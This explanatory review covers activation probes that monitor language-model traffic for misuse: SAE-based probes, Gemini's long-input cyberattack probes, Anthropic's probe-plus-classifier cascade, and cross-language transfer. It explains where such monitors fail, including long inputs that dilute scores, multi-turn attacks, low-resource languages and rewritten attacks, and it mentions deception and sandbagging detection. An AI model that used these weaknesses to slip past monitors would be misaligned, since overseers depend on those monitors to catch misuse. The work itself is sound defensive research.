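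This is partly because the autoencoder discards information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on activations that an SAE had reconstructed (ĥ in the formula). These probes scored lower than probes trained on the original activations, by 0.002 (presumably AUROC) on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the new data. The lost information mattered much more on the new data, where SAE features were supposed to help.

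Smith and colleagues did find SAEs useful for checking their data. One feature showed that the harmless training examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. Removing them probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison may understate the practical value of SAEs.

They also cite a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes.

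Goodfire cites one exception, *Sieve*, a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs beat other methods with little training data. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the task was to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. That involves changing a model's output, so the result only indirectly supports using SAE features to classify text.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputes what such experiments reveal about SAEs. He argues that they test whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, and that it might not, even with a perfect SAE. He thinks a fairer test of interpretability would be to have people choose or remove features based on what they represent.

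### Possible reasons for the different result

Goodfire suggests that its synthetic-to-real shift may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Smith and colleagues tested their linear probe on new jailbreaks that were clearly easy for it, so their results don't show how it would perform under a difficult shift. But the SAE probe was already ahead on Goodfire's mixed-language training distribution, so the size of the shift may explain why its lead grew but not why it had one.

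Goodfire also points to its smaller expansion factor, 8 compared with mostly 32 in earlier work. A larger autoencoder might split one phone-number feature into several, such as one for mobile numbers and another for numbers with brackets, and a probe trained on a small dataset could learn to use only some of them. Kantamneni and colleagues provide evidence against this explanation. One of their autoencoders had about 16,000 features for 3,584 numbers per token, an expansion factor below 5, and the number of features made relatively little difference. Their test with wrong labels used this small autoencoder and still found no advantage. However, their distribution-shift test used only a larger one, with an expansion factor of about 37.

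Tyagi and Heimersheim got worse results with a larger autoencoder in their spam experiments, but that autoencoder also kept fewer features active per token, an average of 259 compared with 408. Kantamneni and colleagues found that more active features help. Goodfire doesn't state how many features its autoencoder kept active. Goodfire's Japanese experiment also used an expansion factor of 32, and the SAE probe still performed better.

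Another of Goodfire's explanations is that it labelled individual tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts by taking each feature's maximum across the text. This is only partly right, because Kantamneni and colleagues mainly used the last token. When they used the maximum, on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. Adding attention probes on raw activations to the baselines cut the 19.6% to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

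Keeping track of position matters for detecting personal data. In an experiment in *Speculative Probing* (2026), researchers inserted documents with personal data into longer texts. A probe that combined each text into one vector was 72% accurate, while two methods that kept track of position were 100% accurate. But both kinds of probe at Rakuten labelled individual tokens, so position alone can't explain why SAE features worked better than raw activations. It may matter more that a phone number is a simpler concept than harmful intent, and so more likely to have its own feature. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes in the Kantamneni study did better on simple datasets where one feature was highly relevant.

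Language is a more promising explanation. Goodfire notes that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support Japanese, and the SAE probe led except, mainly, on English-only data. The autoencoder was also trained on Japanese web text, so it could have features for Japanese names and addresses that would be hard to learn from a limited synthetic dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tested an SAE probe on three translated datasets, although Goodfire describes earlier studies as English-only. Their probe had no training examples in the new language, so its task was harder than that of Rakuten's probes, which had synthetic examples in both languages.

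In the Latent Space interview, Deng instead attributed the SAE probes' advantage to noisy data, and said they had shown no such advantage when the data was good. The experiment with wrong labels supports her, but the results of Kantamneni and colleagues don't. The two experiments aren't equivalent, because Kantamneni and colleagues had only two classes, so reversing half of the labels left no information about which was correct.

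One dataset in their study does show how SAE features might help with wrong labels. They found that many sentences in CoLA, a public grammar dataset, seemed mislabeled. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the corrected labels more often than logistic regression did. Overall, though, the two were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse on the other sentences.

The type of classifier could also explain the result, but Goodfire doesn't discuss it. A decision tree tests one number at a time. In the two-number example, if the direction (0.6, 0.8) represented phone numbers, a tree could detect them with one test on feature 3. With the raw activation, it would need many tests on the activation's two numbers to approximate the same direction. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the individual entries of an activation are unlikely to have special meaning,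 so tree-based methods may be a poor fit for raw activations.

The attention probe results fit this explanation. Attention probes can combine all the entries of an activation at once, and the raw-activation version transferred better than the activation probe, which used XGBoost. However, Goodfire also tried logistic regression on raw activations and found that XGBoost worked better, which is evidence against the explanation. Goodfire doesn't say which data it used for this comparison. If it used synthetic data, XGBoost may not have been the best method on real messages. Testing logistic regression on the real messages with both inputs would help settle this.

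### Related evidence from 2026

No one appears to have independently replicated the Rakuten result. Several studies from 2026 compare SAE features with raw activations on other tasks, and in most of them the raw activations perform better.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests linear probes and SAEs on artificial activations, where the true features are known by construction. The probes detected these features with an average F1 score of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Badly labelled text can't explain this gap.

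The gap can be larger on real models. In one case in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), activations rebuilt by an SAE kept only 26% of a probe's margin, which measures how decisively it separates the classes. On an image dataset in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier on the original activations had an F1 score of 0.998, while the best combination of SAE features had 0.897. The linear classifier had more supervision, which gave it an advantage.

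These studies measure how much information SAE features retain, not how well a probe transfers. A probe could lose some information and still do better on new text if it also lost the artefacts. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested a version of this idea on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without an SAE. They split the activations into principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most, then trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception.

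A probe on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. When Yoo and Skapars used labelled test data to select about 15 components, but still trained the probes only on the role-playing data, AUROC rose to 0.929 and 0.832. Restricting the input can therefore greatly improve transfer, but choosing the right components required data that developers usually don't have.

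Choosing the components with the most variance gave far worse results on both tests, and those the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activations. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model read examples for each component and judge whether it represented something general. The 19 components with the best ratings, chosen without test data, gave an AUROC of 0.881 for insider trading and 0.662 for sandbagging.

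This is close to the test that Marks recommends, because it selects directions by their meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used a language model to remove irrelevant SAE features. Two of their three probes improved on shifted data, by 0.024 and 0.052 AUROC, but this recovered only a small part of the AUROC lost to the shift. Goodfire could run a more realistic test on Rakuten's probes by removing the features that reflect the generator's style and measuring recall on the real messages again.

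## Long inputs and live traffic: the Gemini probes

Goodfire's classifiers process Rakuten's messages in sections of 128 tokens, while Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that length alone can make a probe useless. They trained a linear probe on short prompts and averaged its scores over the whole input. It missed 99.1% of requests for cyberattacks in long inputs. With a new way of combining the scores, a probe trained without long inputs missed only 3.0%.

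### Which data is real

The probes flag requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. They classify only the user's input, not the model's reply.

Kramár and colleagues took their training, validation and test data from different sources, so every test set differs in some way from the training data.

| Test set | Source | Similar data in training? | Similar data used to set the threshold? |
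|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Real traffic with personal data removed, plus some data from Gemini's own training | Yes | Yes |
| Long harmless inputs | Real coding requests combined with public code | No | No |
| Short hard negatives | Curated by cybersecurity experts | Yes | No |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic | Yes | No |
| Short attacks | Curated by cybersecurity experts | Yes | Yes |
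| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic | Yes | No |
| Long attacks | Short attacks combined with public code | No | No |
| Known jailbreaks | Altered versions of the short attacks | No | No |
| Rewritten attacks | Short attacks rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | No |

The ordinary short prompts are the closest to live traffic. The training prompts came from one Google product, and the validation and test prompts came from another. None of the validation prompts were about coding, but all of the test prompts were. A low false-alarm rate on this test set is therefore good evidence that a probe can handle ordinary requests from a new source.

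The long inputs are less realistic because no user sent them. Kramár and colleagues made the harmless ones by adding code from related public repositories to real coding requests until the inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks in a similar way. Real long inputs could contain very different material, such as legal documents or months of chat history.

The training set had 3,175 examples, only 41 of them multi-turn conversations. All the probes use activations from the layer halfway through the model. Most of them first pass each token's activation through a small neural network, so they aren't linear. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

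### How length defeats the mean and the maximum

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose a probe's scores for ordinary tokens have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A harmful request contains 50 tokens that indicate harm, and their scores have a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation. All the scores are independent.

In a 100-token message that contains the request, the mean score is (50·5 + 50·0)/100 = 2.5. The means of harmless 100-token messages vary around 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a threshold of 1 works almost perfectly. In a 900,000-token input, the same request raises the mean by only 50·5/900,000 = 0.00028. The means of harmless inputs of that length have a standard deviation of 1/√900,000 = 0.00105, almost four times the increase. Lowering the threshold can't fix this, because the request has almost no effect on how the input ranks against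 harmless ones.

Suppose the probe takes the maximum token score in a text and flags the text if that score is above 4. An ordinary token scores above 4 about 3 times in 100,000, so a harmless 100-token message has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm. A harmless input of 900,000 tokens will contain about 28 tokens that score above 4 by chance, so the probe will flag practically every harmless input of that length.

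Taking the maximum at least preserves the signal. Raising the threshold to 5.6 would reduce false alarms on the long inputs to about 1%, and at least one of the 50 telling tokens would almost certainly still exceed it. But the probe would then miss more short requests with few telling tokens. For a request with only two, the detection rate would fall from 97% at a threshold of 4 to 47% at 5.6. Kramár and colleagues had no long inputs in the data they used to set thresholds, so they couldn't have made this correction.

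An attention probe can give telling tokens more weight, but length also dilutes their effect here. Suppose each telling token gets 148 times (e⁵) the weight of an ordinary one. The telling tokens then have 99% of the total weight in the 100-token message but 0.8% in the long input, so the score falls from almost 5 to 0.04. For the telling tokens to have half the total weight in the long input, each would need about 18,000 times the weight of an ordinary token.

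A rolling mean avoids both problems by averaging the scores over every run of 10 tokens and taking the highest average. The averages of ordinary runs have a standard deviation of only 0.32. At a threshold of 2, a harmless input of 900,000 tokens has about a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, while a run of 10 telling tokens averages 5, so the same threshold works for short and long inputs. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and averaging them removes less noise.

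Length also matters in much shorter texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares pooling rules for detecting hallucinations in generated answers. On one model, max-pooling's lead over mean-pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

On short texts, neither rule may be best. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), which uses texts of at most 512 tokens, reading only the last token gave an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite for the last token, so the best rule also depends on the task.

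### The formulas for the new pooling rules

Let yⱼ be the output of the small neural network for token j. The attention probe weights tokens as in the first section, but it has several heads, each with its own weighting vector q and scoring vector v. For one head, the rule is

attention = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ), where aⱼ = e^(q · yⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(q · yᵢ)

The sums cover every token in the input, and the probe adds up the results from all its heads.

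MultiMax, the first new rule, drops the weights and takes each head's highest score:

MultiMax = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

The maximum of rolling means keeps the attention weights but applies them within windows of 10 tokens. For one head and a window ending at token t, the calculation is

rₜ = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, with both sums running from j = t − 9 to t

score = maxₜ rₜ

The division uses only the weights inside the window, so harmless text elsewhere in the input can't dilute the result.

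The four-token message from the first section had token scores of 0, 1, 4 and −1, with attention weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Ignoring the bias, attention gives 2.5 and MultiMax with one head gives 4. With windows of two tokens, the rolling means are 0.67, 3.25 and 3.29, and the score is the largest of these, 3.29.

Each of these rules can be computed as the model reads the input, without storing a million activations. For attention, the probe keeps a running average A and the total weight so far. When a new token arrives with score s, the average becomes A + β(s − A), where β is the new token's share of the updated total weight. The computation grows linearly with input length.

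### Results on long inputs

The table shows the main results. "Selected probe" uses the maximum of rolling means and is the design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments. The last column is a weighted error that combines all nine test sets.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Weighted error |
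|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% | 21.93% |
| Trained and used with MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
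| Trained with rolling means, used with MultiMax | 1.7% | 1.9% | 22.0% | 11.5% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 2.21% |

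As the dilution example predicts, the linear mean and attention probes hardly ever flag a long input, so they raise almost no false alarms on them. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless inputs and missed 87.9% of the attacks, yet they introduce MultiMax to fix the opposite problem, attention probes raising too many false alarms on long inputs.

The probe trained with attention and used with MultiMax caught every long attack, but chance peaks led it to flag 44% of the harmless inputs. Using MultiMax during training as well reduced this to 7.8%, perhaps because the training then penalised any harmless text with a single high-scoring token. However, a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. Results for several MultiMax probes varied widely between training runs, so their exact rates are uncertain.

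The selected probe kept both error rates low. The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 inputs. If that was the size, the selected probe missed 7 of them and the linear mean probe missed 229.

Prompted language models can also fail on long inputs. Flash Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models, missed more than half of the long attacks.

Training on long inputs works about as well as changing the pooling rule. An ordinary attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations are too large to fit in the training chips' memory. With 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, a single million-token input would need about 8 gigabytes for its activations. A developer training one probe might accept the extra cost, but it would be a serious obstacle to comparing thousands of designs.

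Kramár and colleagues did make such a comparison with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at pooling rules similar to MultiMax. The design in the table learned its weights without long inputs, but AlphaEvolve used errors on some long inputs to choose between designs, so this design's result is weaker evidence that a probe can handle a length its developers never tested.

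The new rolling and MultiMax rules seem to help mainly when length changes. Kramár and colleagues also tested them with Gemma 2 9B on public classification datasets, using training and test texts from the same source, and ordinary attention pooling did as well or slightly better.

### Multi-turn conversations

Even with the length problem solved, the selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which the user's purpose becomes clear only over several messages, and flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security. Both figures come from synthetic conversations.

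The two probes that missed the fewest multi-turn attacks flagged more than 70% of the harmless conversations. They seem to have responded to the subject of cybersecurity more than to the user's purpose, much like Schwarz's probes on matched pairs. A 10-token window may also work poorly for an attack spread over several messages, although the activations inside the window can contain information from earlier messages.

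Another reason may be that the probes were trained on only 41 conversations, which gave them little chance to learn how a harmless discussion of security differs from one that turns into an attack. The test was also small. The percentages are consistent with 61 harmless conversations and 259 attacks, so each false alarm changes the false alarm rate by 1.6 points.

Scoring a conversation repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. If a probe checks the conversation after each of 20 messages, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) therefore recommends measuring false alarms per task instead of per check. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for AI agents, thresholds meant to produce a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%, though repeated checks may not be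 the only reason.

### How the weighted error works

The weighted error determines both the probes' thresholds and their final ranking. Kramár and colleagues present it as a weighted average over datasets, but their published totals match only if the error rates are averaged within three groups first:

weighted error = (50F + 2N + 5M) / 57

F is the average false-alarm rate on ordinary short and long inputs, N is the average on the two sets of hard negatives, and M is the average share of attacks missed across the five attack sets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, these are 0.5%, 16.9% and 11.5%, which gives (25 + 33.8 + 57.5)/57 = 2.04%.

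Each probe's threshold is set to minimize weighted error on the validation data, which contains only ordinary prompts and short attacks. Because attacks are rare in real traffic, the weights make a 0.1 percentage point increase in the false alarm rate worthwhile only if the rate of missed attacks falls by more than 1 point.

The selected probe's 2.64% is a weighted error, not the share of messages it gets wrong. For example, the probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A classifier that never flagged anything would miss every attack and still have a weighted error of only 500/57 = 8.8%. By this measure, the linear probe with a moving average is barely better than having no monitor, and the MultiMax probe with 44% false alarms on long inputs is much worse than having none.

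### Whether a probe beats the language models

The probe trained with rolling means and used with MultiMax had a weighted error of 2.50%, lower than Flash Lite's 3.71% but higher than Flash's 2.04% and Pro's 2.21%. Kramár and colleagues write that this probe outperforms all the language models. That claim is wrong on their main results, but they kept it in the fourth version of the paper.

It may be left over from an earlier choice of weights. Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. With the original weights, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probe named in the claim had an error of 0.95%, almost the same as Pro.

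The ranking changes partly because a probe's threshold can be adjusted to suit the error weights, while a prompted model's yes-or-no answers stay the same. Under the original weights, the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and missed 10% of long attacks. Under the final weights, those rates were 0.7% and 3%. Whether a probe or a language model is better can therefore depend on how much a developer weighs false alarms against missed attacks.

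With the final weights, the selected probe did worse than Flash on ordinary traffic and on attacks. It flagged an average of 1.0% of ordinary inputs and missed 16.5% of attacks, compared with 0.5% and 11.5% for Flash. It did better on hard negatives, flagging 9% compared with Flash's 17%. These differences are uncertain because the error bars are wide.

The paper's broader claim, that the best probes perform about as well as Flash and Pro at a small fraction of the cost, is easier to defend. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues also reduced the error by passing uncertain cases to a language model.

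### What Google reports about deployment

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google's deployed probes, but they don't report how those probes perform on live traffic, including the share of messages flagged, the share of alarms that were correct or an estimate of missed attacks. They also don't say whether the deployed probe is the one they selected, or what happens when it raises an alarm.

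The best available guide is the test on ordinary short prompts, where the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of them. At that rate, a million harmless coding requests would produce about 7,000 false alarms. If the same traffic contained 100 short attacks and the probe caught 91 of them, as its test results suggest, only about 1 in 80 alarms would be correct. The AlphaEvolve design flagged 0.1% of the ordinary prompts but missed more of the multi-turn attacks.

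### Anthropic's figures from live traffic

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from live traffic for the two-stage system from the first section, in which a probe screens traffic for a text-based classifier. The system blocks requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its probe was trained on synthetic data.

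Anthropic tested its system, a probe followed by a second check, on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live messages without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Blocking everything the probe flagged would have refused over 100 times as many queries, though Anthropic could set the probe's threshold low because a second check followed.

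Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the 500 refused queries could have been attempts to get dangerous information. If almost all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05% and may be lower.

Anthropic also calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The paper's own comparison shows a much smaller improvement:

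| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, without a probe | 100% | 0.073% |
| One text-based classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two text-based classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a text-based classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

On these figures, refusals fell by about a third from the previous generation. The version with two text-based classifiers refused even fewer queries, at 0.036%. The probe's main benefit was that it used about an eighth of that version's compute. The comparison is approximate because the systems guarded different Claude models.

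The original classifiers added 23.7% to compute, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% of extra compute that Anthropic reports for the new system.

These rates may not hold for cyber misuse, where harmful requests look much more like everyday work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is also deploying probes to flag cyber misuse of Claude in real time. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), the company expects blocking suspicious traffic to cause friction for legitimate use.

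## Inputs in languages other than English

A probe trained on English text can work in other languages because a language model represents a sentence and its translation in similar ways. English-trained probes lose very little accuracy in widely used languages such as French and Spanish. They give harmful requests lower scores in low-resource languages, which have little text on the web for a model to learn from. Researchers disagree about whether a new threshold is enough to correct this, or whether the probe can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

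### Shared meaning in the middle layers

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, measured how similar translations look inside Llama-3.3-70B. They ran English sentences and their translations through the model and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens. They then compared these averages by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For each layer, they calculated

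U-Score = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

If translated pairs had an average similarity of 0.8 and unrelated pairs 0.5, the U-Score would be 0.3. The subtraction is needed because sentences with unrelated meanings can still have similar activations.

Averaged over 53 languages, the U-Score was highest in the middle layers, peaking at layer 57 of 81. It was much lower for 20 artificial ciphers, such as base64 encoding. On four sets of toxic and harmless text, a small neural network that used layer 57 activations to detect harm was 73% accurate on average, compared with 64% for layer 10, 68% for layer 75 and 59% for the last layer. A developer who picks a layer using mostly English data, as McKenzie and colleagues did with the same model, may miss the one that transfers best to other languages.

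A high U-Score shows that translations have similar activations overall, but those similarities might not include harmfulness. There is more direct evidence that models share a refusal mechanism across languages. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in the activations that makes a model refuse English requests. Removing it also stopped refusals in thirteen other languages. However, this doesn't establish that the representation of harm is also shared, since a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it.

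### What can go wrong in a new language

The model may process the language too poorly for its activations to contain the information the probe needs. Verma and colleagues found that their harm classifier was generally more accurate in languages where Llama could tell positive from negative film reviews. The relationship was loose, and the classifier sometimes worked fairly well even in languages where Llama's accuracy on the reviews was close to chance.

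A model's replies can also show that it processes a language poorly. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers read four models' replies to prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Qwen 2.5 often switched from Twi to French, Wolof or Yoruba, and its Amharic output contained badly corrupted script. AfriqueQwen copied Twi prompts back and inserted Bible verses. When a model processes a language this poorly, its activations may contain very little information about what the user wants.

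The same content also takes many more tokens in some languages than in others. Balani and Panda divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number of words in the English original. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 1.07 in Mandarin, 5.16 in Amharic and 8.19 in Telugu.

Splitting text into many more small tokens could hurt a probe that reads only the last token, because the model has to bring together information from all of them. A fixed window also covers less text when each word takes more tokens. With Qwen's tokenizer, the 10-token window that Kramár and colleagues used for Gemini would hold the equivalent of about nine English words in Mandarin, but little more than one in Telugu.

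Finally, all the scores in a language can shift together, so that the old threshold no longer fits.

### Lower scores on harmful requests

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) looked for such a shift in 23 languages and three models. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten languages, including English, French and Japanese, are high-resource, with more than 1% each. Seven, including Arabic and Hindi, are medium-resource, with 0.1% to 1% each. The six low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

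The models refused far fewer harmful requests in the low-resource languages:

| Harmful requests refused | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

Refusals of harmless requests stayed low, at about 10% in the low-resource languages. GPT-4o-mini labelled the refusals, and its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 600 replies. Most of its errors were replies wrongly labelled as refusals, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

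A language's share of the web doesn't fully determine how a model behaves in that language. Llama refused only 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, which is high-resource by this measure but not officially supported by the model, as Goodfire noted in the Rakuten study.

Aziz and colleagues built a mean-difference probe like Schwarz's to test whether the activations still distinguished harmful requests. They trained it on examples from all ten high-resource languages, which makes the test easier than transfer from English alone, because a direction computed from ten languages is less likely to depend on features of any one of them.

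The direction predicted labels and also affected the models' behaviour. When Aziz and colleagues removed it from the middle layers, the refusal rate for harmful requests in the high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

The same direction still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in all of them. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often encode that a request is harmful but don't refuse it. For example, Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic.

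Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Suppose that in high-resource languages, harmful requests average a score of 4 and harmless ones 0, and that scores within each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that in a low-resource language, the averages fall to 2 and −1.

| Invented example | Threshold | Recall | False alarms | AUROC |
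|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource language | 2 | 98% | 2% | 0.998 |
| Low-resource language, old threshold | 2 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.983 |
| Low-resource language, new threshold | 0.5 | 93% | 7% | 0.983 |

AUROC barely falls, but the old threshold misses half of the harmful requests.

### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

The threshold is a single number, so estimating it takes very little data. In the invented example, a developer could set it halfway between the average harmful score and the average harmless score. With one labelled example per class, the threshold would typically be off by about 0.7. An error of that size would give 79% recall and 1% false alarms if the threshold were too high, or 99% recall and 21% false alarms if it were too low. With 32 examples per class, the typical error would fall to about 0.1.

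Learning a new direction takes much more data than choosing a new threshold, because an activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. Aziz and colleagues compared the two approaches. For each low-resource language, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a few labelled examples, then measured F1 on new prompts with that threshold. Choosing a threshold with one or two examples per class often improved the high-resource direction's F1. With so few examples, a direction learned from the target language alone usually did worse than the high-resource direction with a new threshold.

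Another classifier used ten directions from the high-resource languages instead of one. Given 32 examples per class in the target language, it flagged 91% of harmful requests on Gemma, 84% on Qwen and 68% on Llama. The threshold was therefore not the only problem on Llama.

Examples in one low-resource language could often substitute for examples in another. When Aziz and colleagues added examples from one language and tested on another, rather than using the same language for both, average F1 fell from 0.912 to 0.908 for Gemma, from 0.843 to 0.792 for Qwen and from 0.804 to 0.628 for Llama. The researchers found no consistent pattern by language family or script, so a developer can't assume that examples in Swahili will help with Yoruba just because the languages are related.

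Aziz and colleagues then used the classifier to change the models' replies. They added the harmfulness direction to the activations when the classifier labelled a request harmful, and removed that direction otherwise. With 32 target-language examples per class, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2% across the low-resource languages, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

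Better detection didn't always lead to refusal. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests to Qwen, but Qwen still answered most of them. This matters less for a monitoring probe, which can raise an alarm whatever the model does next.

The threshold results don't show how well this method would work under a strict limit on false alarms. The threshold that maximizes F1 on a test set with similar numbers of harmful and harmless requests is very different from one suited to live traffic, where almost everything is harmless. A developer also can't verify a 1% false-positive rate with 32 harmless examples, because one false alarm would put the rate at about 3%.

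### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Balani and Panda argue that Aziz and colleagues made the task too easy. The harmless requests in that study came from Alpaca and have little in common with requests for weapons or malware. Schwarz had already shown, using matched pairs in English, that a probe can do much worse when the two classes resemble each other.

Balani and Panda trained logistic regression probes on English prompts only, then applied them to machine translations of those prompts into nine languages. In the easy condition, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. In the hard condition, both came from XSTest. Each condition had its own probe, which read the layer that worked best for its English data.

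The table gives AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B in both conditions and on Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use, in the hard condition only. The last column gives Qwen's tokens per English word where Balani and Panda state the figure in their text.

| Language | Easy, Qwen | Hard, Qwen | Hard, Aya | Tokens per word, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | |
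| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 | |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 | |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 1.07 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 | |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 5.34 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 8.19 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 | |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 | 5.16 |

The easy results on Qwen agree with those of Aziz and colleagues. Balani and Panda describe them as above 0.98 in every language, but the Amharic result was slightly below that. On Aya, Amharic was lower still, at 0.912.

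In the hard condition, the probe remained accurate in French and Spanish but lost much of its ranking ability in the three low-resource languages. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic on Qwen runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have performed no better than chance.

A new threshold can't fix a loss of this size. If the scores in both classes followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold at an AUROC of 0.786 would classify only 71% of Swahili requests correctly. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe would catch about 11% of the harmful ones. For Amharic, the best threshold would classify only 54% of requests correctly.

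### What the XSTest comparison measures

Balani and Panda describe XSTest incorrectly. They write that their 200 harmful prompts are its contrast set, which they define as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines the contrast set as the unsafe prompts, and the other 250 prompts as safe ones that sound dangerous. For example, killing a Python process is safe, while killing a person is not.

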